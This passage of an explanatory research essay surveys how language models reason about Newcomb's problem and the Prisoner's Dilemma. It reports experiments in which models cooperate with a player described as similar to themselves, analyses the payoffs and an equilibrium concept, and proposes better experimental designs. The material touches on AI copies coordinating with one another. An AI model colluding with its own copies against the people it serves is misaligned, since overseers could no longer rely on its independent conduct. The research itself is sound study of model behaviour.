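A better survey would raise the sure sum to $100,000 and describe a predictor that uses only statistics about people's backgrounds. If theists and atheists then gave similar answers, the original difference probably came from beliefs about the predictor. If they still differed, the survey could ask both groups what would happen if a device fixed the choice. If people who agreed about that and about the predictor's accuracy still chose differently, that would be much better evidence that they followed different rules.

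### What language models say about decision theory

Oesterheld and co-authors (2024) assembled a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models. Capability questions test whether a model can reason correctly about such problems, for instance by working out what a given theory recommends. Attitude questions elicit its view where the theories disagree. Separating the two is useful because a model's preference for CDT isn't very informative if the model can't work out what EDT recommends.

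Oesterheld and co-authors found that more capable models tend to have attitudes more favorable to EDT. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

More capable models may be more inclined to accept EDT's reasoning, but they may also form different beliefs about the problems. A model that reads carefully might believe the predictor's stated accuracy, where a weaker one forgets it. It might also think of itself as a program that someone could copy or run twice, which would give even a causal agent a reason to take one box. The capability questions test whether a model can apply the theories, but not which of these beliefs explains its attitudes.

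### Telling a model how similar the other player is

Kundu and colleagues varied a stated belief directly. They had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers for each setting. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
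|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Jumps sharply to 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Climbs to 100% over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reaches 70% at a similarity of 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Stays at 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed throughout, rising slowly |

The six models in the first three rows began to cooperate every time at a similarity between 60% and 80%. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning. According to its classifications, the reasoning was mostly about maximizing the player's own payoff and seldom appealed to the players' combined payoff, so altruism probably doesn't explain the cooperation. As the similarity score rose, the reasoning relied more on the idea that similar players will make the same decision.

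The similarity score plays much the same role as the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem. The models interpreted the score in different ways, which affects when they should cooperate. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let X be the stated similarity.

Most of the models that treated X as the probability of a matching move assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 3X and defecting is worth 2, so an evidential agent cooperates when X is above 2/3. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite move. Defecting is then worth 2X + 5(1 − X), so the agent cooperates only when X is above 5/6. At a score of 75%, an evidential agent would therefore cooperate under the first assumption and defect under the second. An observer who saw it defect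 might mistake it for a causal agent.

Kundu and colleagues develop the first kind of reasoning into an equilibrium concept. Each player considers switching strategy and expects the other to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise to keep its strategy. An outcome is stable if neither player expects to gain by switching. When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, the players settle on the best outcome they can reach by acting alike. With the payoffs above, mutual defection is stable up to b = 2/3, and mutual cooperation is stable from b = 2/3 upward. The models' choices moved in the expected direction when Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs, and fitted the theory better when the models reasoned for longer.

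GPT 5.4 mini's results look most like CDT. Its reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision maker that it couldn't control, and it defected even at 100% similarity. If it accepted that the other player would make the same move, its D_E was close to 1 and its D_C was 0, so its defection fits CDT but not EDT. It might instead have thought that players could be 100% similar in general and still choose differently here. Claude Haiku's results don't fit either rule on any simple reading of the score, because more similarity should never make cooperation less attractive.

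A small credence in influence explains one-boxing at the usual stakes more easily than it explains the cooperation. With the payoffs in the example, a causal agent would cooperate only if it thought its choice made a difference of more than 2/3 to the probability that the other player cooperates. A model that cooperates only when the stated similarity is high is therefore unlikely to be a causal agent acting on a small credence in influence. It could still be following functional decision theory, which also recommends cooperating with a close enough copy.

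### What a stipulated belief controls for

A prompt can state that a predictor is right 99% of the time and that the model's choice has no effect on the prediction. If the model accepts both statements and takes both boxes, its answer is evidence that it follows CDT rather than EDT. But other results from Kundu and colleagues suggest that a model's beliefs can differ from what the prompt states.

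Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. These models seem to have responded partly to the wording, which would make their choices a poor guide to D.

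The models cooperated more consistently when they judged the similarity themselves. Kundu and colleagues showed them the other player's answers and written reasoning, and the models systematically rated the other player as very similar. The experimenters measured a belief that the models had formed from evidence, but it was a belief about similarity, which can differ from a belief about what the other player will do. In a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which Kundu and colleagues cite, cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did, not on whether the two were the same model.

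Asking a person for her probabilities may change what she then chooses. Experimenters can avoid this problem more easily with a language model, by asking for the probabilities in one run and presenting the choice in a fresh run that contains no trace of the question. They can also repeat this with different stated accuracies for the predictor. If the opaque box may hold $1 million and the sure sum is $490,000, an evidential agent that accepts the stated accuracy should take both boxes at 70% and only the opaque box at 80%. A causal agent that is certain it has no influence on what the opaque box contains should take both boxes at either accuracy.

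Researchers could also test whether a model takes one box because it may be a simulation. They could compare its choices when the predictor runs a copy of the model and when an equally accurate predictor uses statistics about similar models.

Even a model that accepts every statement in a prompt may have different beliefs when the prompt doesn't supply them. The six models that always cooperated at a stated similarity of 100% almost always defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity. They may have followed the same rule in both cases, and the prompt may have changed only what they expected the other player to do. If so, two copies of one of these models would probably both defect if they weren't told about each other, even though each follows a rule that recommends cooperating with a copy.
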